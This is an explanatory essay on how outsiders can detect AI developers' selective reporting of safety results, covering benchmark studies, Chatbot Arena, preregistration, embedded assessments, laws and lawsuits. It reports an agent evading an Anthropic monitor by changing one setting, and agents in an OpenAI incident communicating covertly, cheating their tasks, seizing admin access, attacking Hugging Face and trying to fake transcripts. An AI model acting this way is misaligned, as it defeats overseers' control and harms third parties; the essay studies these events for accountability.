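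The antidepressant trials are a good case to practise on because Turner and colleagues found the missing results. According to the FDA, 51% of the trials succeeded, but 48 of the 51 that journals published appeared successful. If the journals had published 51 trials regardless of their results and described them accurately, the chance of 48 or more successes would have been less than one in a billion. A reader without the FDA's files would have had to estimate the success rate another way, for instance from each trial's size and the drugs' apparent strength, but even a fairly poor estimate would have revealed a gap this large.

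Nobody seems to have published a count like this for system cards, and the hard part would be finding the right rate to compare them with. A possible starting point is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from outside evaluators and classified 211 (19%) as adverse. But one test can produce several findings. Outside evaluators also look for weaknesses, and may be more likely to write up a test when they find one. A developer that ran routine checks could honestly find problems much less often.

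The calculation also depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose the developer's 12 tests form six pairs, such as two tests of whether the model helps with phishing, and both tests in a pair always give the same result. The developer then has only six chances to find a problem, and the probability that all 12 tests are clean rises to 0.8⁶, or 0.26.

| Assumption | Chance that 12 tests are all clean | Chance that 20 tests are all clean |
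|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 0.069 | 0.012 |
| Tests in pairs that always agree | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tests in groups of four that always agree | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Half of models have problems in 5% of tests, the other half in 35% | 0.27 | 0.18 |

In the last row, outsiders still find problems 20% of the time on average, but some models are much safer than others. A long run of clean results may therefore come from one of the safer models, and its developer would give that explanation.

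Results on different capability tests are strongly related. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a single number for each model's general ability to predict its score on each benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, these predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average. Results on different safety tests are less closely related, but a developer's tests of one danger probably overlap a good deal.

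A developer may report no problems for other innocent reasons. It may find a problem, fix it, run the test again and report the second result, which accurately describes the model on sale. An outsider who checks many cards will also find some long series of tests that found no problems by chance. If 30 honest developers each ran 12 independent tests, about two would have no problems to report.

A developer can also defeat this check by publishing an occasional failure, as in the earlier example of 19 passes and one failure. Even if the tests are independent, 12 of them have a 27% chance of finding at most one problem in total, so a card that reports one problem and 11 clean results looks normal.

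### Comparing published tests with unpublished ones

If developers mainly publish results for tests on which their models do well, those models should do worse on tests that developers ignore. Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, looked for this pattern in capability benchmarks. Google DeepMind, itself an AI developer, paid for the work, and two of its researchers took part.

The method has to deal with the fact that different models take different tests. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

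score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, much as one can rank chess players who have never met by their results against others. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the resulting scale.

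The researchers then divided the benchmarks into two groups. The first contained those on which at least one of eight large developers had ever published a score, and the second contained the rest. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the ones that developers ignored tended to be newer and harder. This left nine in the first group, and they chose the ten from the second that had results for the most models. They estimated every model's ability separately from each group, then repeated the estimates with different benchmarks as the fixed point of the scale.

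On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers had published. That gap equals two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. To test whether chance could explain it, Ho and colleagues repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random. On average, about 22% of the random divisions produced a gap at least as large, ranging from 10% to 37% depending on the fixed point, so the result was not statistically significant.

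This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect. If developers' favourite benchmarks had made models look a year more advanced than they were, the gap would have been about 0.55 units, which random divisions would rarely have matched. But the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. If the gaps from random divisions roughly follow a bell curve, the actual gap would have had to reach 0.2 to 0.3 units, or about four to six months of progress, to count as significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the researchers can't tell an advantage of two or three months from no advantage.

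The study also could not detect some kinds of selection, however large. It counted a benchmark as published if any of the eight companies had reported it even once, so one company's selective reporting would be mixed up with the habits of the other seven. Many of the scores came from Epoch AI's own tests or other outsiders, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether companies exaggerate the numbers they report. A benchmark that a developer built in private and never mentioned could not appear in either group. The study covered capabilities such as coding and mathematics, and only one benchmark, a set of hacking challenges called Cybench, is commonly used as a safety evaluation.

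A significant gap would not have proved selective reporting either. Companies publish results on abilities they have worked on and their customers want. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some of Google's did the opposite. If Anthropic publishes coding scores and leaves out GeoBench, it may just be describing what its product is for.

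Repeating the study for safety would be harder. Researchers would need outside results for many models on many safety tests, including tests that developers never mention. The method also relies on one number predicting most scores. Wang and colleagues found that a model can rank first on one safety benchmark and near the bottom on another. A poor result on an unpublished test therefore might not show anything about how the developer chose which results to publish.

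### Looking for hidden trials

Occasionally outsiders can find the missing tests because someone other than the developer ran them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) did this for Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score similar to a chess rating, where a 50-point lead means users prefer the model about 57% of the time.

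Developers could also enter unreleased models under code names. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 of these contests, along with the anonymous models' answers about their identity, and worked out which company each model came from. They found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from university laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when its entries on a separate ranking for images were included.

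A company that tests many versions and releases the one with the best score can benefit both from finding a version that people prefer and from picking one that was lucky with its voters. To show that luck alone can affect scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model without telling the site. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

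The size of the benefit is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena's *Our response* objects that this gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and said even this would fade as new users voted on the released model. The estimates differ because they assume different amounts of variation between versions. If scores follow a bell curve, a 50-point gain from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, while an 11-point gain from 50 versions requires only about 5.

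Arena is right that luck affects a score less as new votes come in, and that a company that tests many versions and releases the best one gives users a better model. It also notes that the scores of the two identical copies were within the margin of error. But Singh and colleagues made the copies identical on purpose, and a company that could keep the higher of two such scores would benefit from that error.

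Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclose this in the paper.

In an earlier reply, Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company later released. Willison found this reply disappointing because it did not answer the main criticism, that companies could test dozens of models and show the public only the winner. People could also have used the unpublished scores to judge how reliably a company makes good models.

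Arena did change some of its rules. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the company's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Under its policy of April 2026, a company that wants a score published at launch must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. This requirement addresses a different problem from the same period, when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to voters. Willison quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

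Private trials are a normal part of developing a model, so finding 27 of them does not show that Meta meant to mislead anyone. But it does let outsiders know how many attempts were behind a published result, which they almost never know for safety tests.

Safety tests rarely leave such traces, because developers mostly run them on their own computers. But readers can sometimes learn that a test happened when an outside body takes part. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI says it gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test its refusals. Readers can then look for the evaluators' results, and ask about them if they can't find them.

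### Following up what outsiders have found

All these methods start from what a developer publishes. Casper, Singh and their colleagues instead started from problems that outsiders had made public and looked for the companies' responses. They searched 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

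Their definition of a response is strict. The company had to publicly document a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly link it to the outsiders' finding. A company that fixed the problem without mentioning who had found it would count among the 154.

Companies may deal with a reported problem without saying so publicly for several reasons. Describing a new safeguard could help people get around it. The company's staff may already have been working on the same weakness, so they would see no reason to credit anyone else. An improvement in the next model might remove the problem as a side effect. The company might also have investigated, decided the finding was mistaken, and told only the evaluators.

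The 25 findings with a documented response are therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate. The public record would look the same if companies had ignored the other 154 or if they had quietly dealt with half of them, which would mean they had acted on 57% of the significant findings.

The study does show that outsiders can confirm little. Customers who read about a serious weakness in a model usually can't find out from public documents whether the company has dealt with it, and neither can officials deciding whether voluntary measures are enough. Government action was also rare. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved a binding measure.

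Outsiders can sometimes learn more by repeating the original test on the company's current model. If the weakness is still there, the company either did nothing or tried something that didn't work. If it has gone, the test can't show whether the company was responding to the finding. The model may also have learned to recognise a test that has been public for a year, so outsiders should change the wording and test for the same weakness in a new setting before concluding that the company fixed it.

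## What can only registration, inside access or legal force reveal?

Comparing system cards will not show outsiders which tests a developer ran but did not report, what earlier drafts of a card contained, or what staff warned their managers about. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely establishes the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Outsiders could learn such things if developers registered their tests in advance, let evaluators work inside the company, or were legally forced to release internal documents.

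### Registering tests in advance

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. Before enrolling patients, the organisation running a drug trial enters it in a public database, stating which treatments it will compare, how many patients it expects and what it will count as success. The entry stays there whatever happens to the trial, so anyone can later look for a matching publication. The database also keeps earlier versions of each entry, so readers can check whether the researchers changed their measure of success. The largest database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and holds over half a million entries (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Leading journals began refusing unregistered trials in 2005, and since 2007 American law has required many trials to register and post their results.

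Turner and colleagues found that reporting of antidepressant trials improved after these rules, though they could not be sure the rules were the cause. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a sharper change among large US government-funded trials of heart disease treatments. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main measure in advance. Better ordinary care may explain part of the drop, since a new treatment has less to add when patients already do well.

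Registration does much less when nobody enforces it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due by law. Results had been posted on time for only 41% of them, and at all for 64%. The government could have fined the sponsors who missed the deadline but had fined none. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and others compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registered plans and found that 58 had dropped planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The journals' editors could have made the same comparison before publishing.

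### What a registered AI test would have to specify

Vaccaro proposes a registration form for experiments on AI agents. It is meant for academic studies of how language models behave in situations such as negotiations, but developers' safety tests involve many of the same choices. Researchers would record the exact version of the model, the full wording of every prompt, the settings that control randomness and the number of retries. If another model judges the answers, they would also record its version and instructions. They would decide beforehand what to do with refusals and unreadable answers. Gringras found that choices like these last two could reverse a safety finding.

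To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model family, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed the effect and presented them as proof that it was general.

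The hardest problem is that developers can run private pilots before registering a study. A drug company can't easily run a secret trial, because it needs hospitals, patients and an ethics committee, but an AI developer can repeat a test for pennies. Researchers filling in Vaccaro's form therefore have to report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether early results shaped the plan, though the form relies on their honesty.

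Suppose a developer privately tests whether its model helps with dangerous requests, using 15 different wordings. The model helps 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points across wordings. The lowest of the 15 results will typically be about 13%. The developer registers that wording, runs the test again and publishes whatever it finds. If the wordings differed only by luck, the new result will be around 20%, and registration will have removed the bias. But if the model really responds differently to different wordings, the new result will be around 13% again, and the bias will remain even though the developer followed its plan.

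Developers also test constantly during training, so there is no single moment before the study to register. A workable scheme would probably exempt those exploratory tests and have the developer register a fixed list of tests that it commits to run on the version it releases, along with the scores it would regard as dangerous. In terms of Dye's model, readers would then know that a result existed for every test on the list. The developer could keep sensitive questions secret by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the document. It could also log every pilot run automatically, but outsiders would have to trust that the log was complete unless one of them had inside access to check it.

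No frontier developer seems to keep a public registry of this kind.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within a developer, usually in its offices, with access much like an employee's. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have long worked this way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* dates the first one at an AI developer to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found, for example, that one monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting. METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. In October METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published the results of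 a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators are well placed to detect selective release because they can compare what they learn from examining systems, reading documents and questioning staff. They could check a system card against the full test records and the unredacted drafts, then ask the people who ran any omitted tests why the results were left out. So far nobody seems to have published an assessment with that purpose. The work at Anthropic and OpenAI has concerned monitoring and one serious incident.

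A developer that decides when to invite evaluators may also skew the findings by choosing a time when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the company time to tidy its documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a continuous presence and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

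### The contract decides what the public learns

Evaluators with full access may still be allowed to publish very little. Depending on their contract, they can publish a detailed report, a summary, only a statement that the assessment took place, or nothing.

Readers seldom learn the terms on which evaluators work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports by developers and outsiders on evaluations of advanced models. Thirteen gave no information about the evaluators' access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were chosen or paid.

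Sometimes outsiders can't even learn that an evaluation is under way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing and when, and that they discuss it by codename. This protects the developer's secrets, and METR would probably get less access without it. But if nothing about the evaluation is ever published, readers have no reason to ask what happened to the results.

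*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings but still allow the evaluators to disclose the purpose and dates of their work. No developer is known to have adopted this compromise. It might persuade a nervous company to take part, and if the company then blocked publication, outsiders could still learn that an assessment had taken place and that its findings were withheld.

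A made-up example shows how much more readers can infer when every assessment leaves a public record of its purpose and dates. Developers host one assessment in each of 200 out of 1,000 three-month periods, and 60 of the assessments find something serious. The developers block publication of 30 of those 60, and of seven of the other 140 because the details are sensitive. With public records, readers will see 37 assessments with no published findings, and a reader who knew these rates could conclude that 30 of them, or 81%, had found something serious. If blocked assessments leave no trace, readers will see only 837 periods without a report, and fewer than 4% of those will include a blocked serious finding.

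A company that understood this would block findings less often, because readers might imagine worse than the truth. It could still protect itself by declining the assessment, or by agreeing to one so narrow that it was unlikely to find much. Some readers, like many players in Jin and colleagues' experiment, may also not be suspicious enough. A customer might take the mere existence of an outside assessment as a good sign.

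METR's first industry-wide pilot let companies withdraw on more generous terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its information. Nothing suggests that a fifth company did, but if one had left after seeing its private results, the published report would have looked the same.

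### What METR could and couldn't learn at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the fullest public example of outsiders working inside a developer after something has gone wrong. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. They read or processed more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

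METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. Each agent's task was to break into a program using a specified flaw and retrieve hidden text. The creators of the test estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours had worked out how to calculate the hidden text without breaking in.

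They didn't submit it, because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such grader, so the calculated answers would have passed.

The investigators also described the events before the attack. On June 26 agents gained full administrator access to the package store. On July 4 their activity brought the store down, so OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and switched to a fresh copy. OpenAI approved a restart on July 7, and by July 8 agents were using the new copy to leave messages. OpenAI had described some of this at the Black Hat security conference, but nobody could have worked it out from a system card.

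However, OpenAI limited the investigators to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later one in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded its internal investigation and planned fixes. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, and had to take OpenAI's word that they had missed no critical steps. They also couldn't query the main model involved. In July METR had called for investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

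OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, while their private report had contained more than 100. As a safeguard, METR stated on the front page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Readers can't check this statement, but the people who made it had seen the removed material, unlike readers of an ordinary system card.

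The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and its summaries tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

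OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, so it probably was not determined to hide something. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account and did not check its claims, so their work should not increase readers' trust in that account.

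### Dependence on the host

METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free computing, worth roughly $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation alone. METR's *Updates* mentions about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. METR could therefore survive financially without the companies' help, but it could not do this work unless they gave it access.

METR is unusually frank about this effect. Its investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. In the earlier pilot, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though customers and legislators might have found them useful. A reader commented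 beneath the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

A commenter on the forum version of the OpenAI investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and thought legislators should consider compelling it after serious incidents. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have to worry about whether the developer would invite them back.

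Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks the content of reports matters as much as access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is too early to focus on having outsiders verify developers' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. No settled methods yet exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

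She gives three reasons. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially awkward for competitors. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards if they had the evidence, and they have less to gain from fast development. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator announces only that a company's risk is low, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company could choose a lenient evaluator without readers noticing.

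That last reason applies to selective release, because a reader who sees only a verdict can't tell which findings the evaluator relied on and which it set aside. But publishing evidence doesn't remove selection if the developer controls the redactions. Cotra acknowledges that intellectual property and limited staff time will always prevent complete openness, and that her own team did not publish the prompts it gave its AI analysts. She still believes a careful reader can interpret the Hugging Face report about as well as she can. That may be true of the published evidence, but unlike that reader, she knows what OpenAI removed.

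### What the laws require

Laws don't depend on an invitation. Four sets of rules now bear on what the largest developers disclose about safety.

| Rules | In effect from | What the public gets | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A safety framework | None required |
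| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | A safety framework, including how the developer uses third parties | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | August 2025 | A summary at most, since the full report goes to regulators | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions |

None of these rules obliges a developer to list every test it ran or publish every unfavourable result. California's law comes closest. A developer can't lawfully omit an assessment it carried out under its own framework from the required summary just because it went badly, but it can summarise forty tests in one paragraph. It may also redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

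SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A judge might decide that a company misled the public by publishing ten passed tests and withholding four failed ones, though no court seems to have ruled on such a case. The ban would not cover selective results about a chatbot's effect on lonely users, because California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York can also fine companies for false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation.

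In Illinois, an auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such duty in any American state. An auditor who compared a developer's reports with its test records might well find results missing from the reports. But a developer that had left out results could still pass if the auditor checked only whether it had followed its own procedures.

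Developers that sign the European Code, as one way of complying with the EU's AI Act, agree to disclose more detail, but in private. They send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. European officials could therefore end up in the same position as the American drug regulator, which knew about poor antidepressant results that the public had never seen. That would still be an improvement, because the records would exist and someone could later ask for them.

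Incident reports have a similar limitation because they go to state officials. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. California's definition of such an incident depends largely on death or injury. KQED reported that the attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions, but it apparently injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' attempts to fake their transcripts might qualify, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that they don't.

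### Employees as a source

Employees often know what a company left out, and some at Meta have said so. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's act adds no whistleblower protections, although the state's general labour law offers some. Signatories of the European Code promise not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities.

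None of this clearly protects an employee who says too much to a private evaluator, and a dispute at OpenAI shows why that matters. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

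Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. A company is entitled to protect its secrets even from a trusted evaluator, and an employee who ignored reasonable rules might deserve dismissal. But a company might also use such rules to punish someone for being too candid. The three wrote in a letter that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals might already have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

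That could happen whichever account is right. An engineer who has watched colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with METR may answer an evaluator's next question more cautiously, or pass it to a lawyer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warned that staff might censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. It suggested that evaluation contracts preserve whistleblowing rights, but the legal protection it proposed was for evaluators. Employees would need something similar, such as a written list of what they may discuss and a promise that the company won't punish them for discussing it.

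### Documents that courts can demand

Discovery in an American lawsuit lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A company that refuses risks a court order and then penalties, so discovery is the most likely way to obtain the drafts and internal messages that might show why a result was not published. OpenAI now faces suits from California, Florida, a group of eight other states and private plaintiffs.

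The plaintiffs can ask only for material relevant to their claims. The states that allege ChatGPT reinforces delusions could seek every test OpenAI ran on that subject, drafts of the system card section that covers it, and staff messages about what to include. They would have trouble justifying a request for OpenAI's virology tests. California could ask for the records on hacking and containment that it says OpenAI withheld in response to its first subpoenas. A private plaintiff could ask which planned tests OpenAI never ran on GPT-4o, whose testing allegedly took a single week.

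Even documents that the plaintiffs obtain may stay secret. Judges often let companies mark commercial material as confidential, and many cases end in settlements before a trial makes anything public. A company can also withhold its lawyers' advice as privileged. If lawyers supervise sensitive research, as employees allege Meta's lawyers did, the company may argue that the research is privileged too. The public can read the tobacco companies' files largely because courts and settlements required the companies to release them. State attorneys general could ask for the same condition in any settlement with OpenAI.
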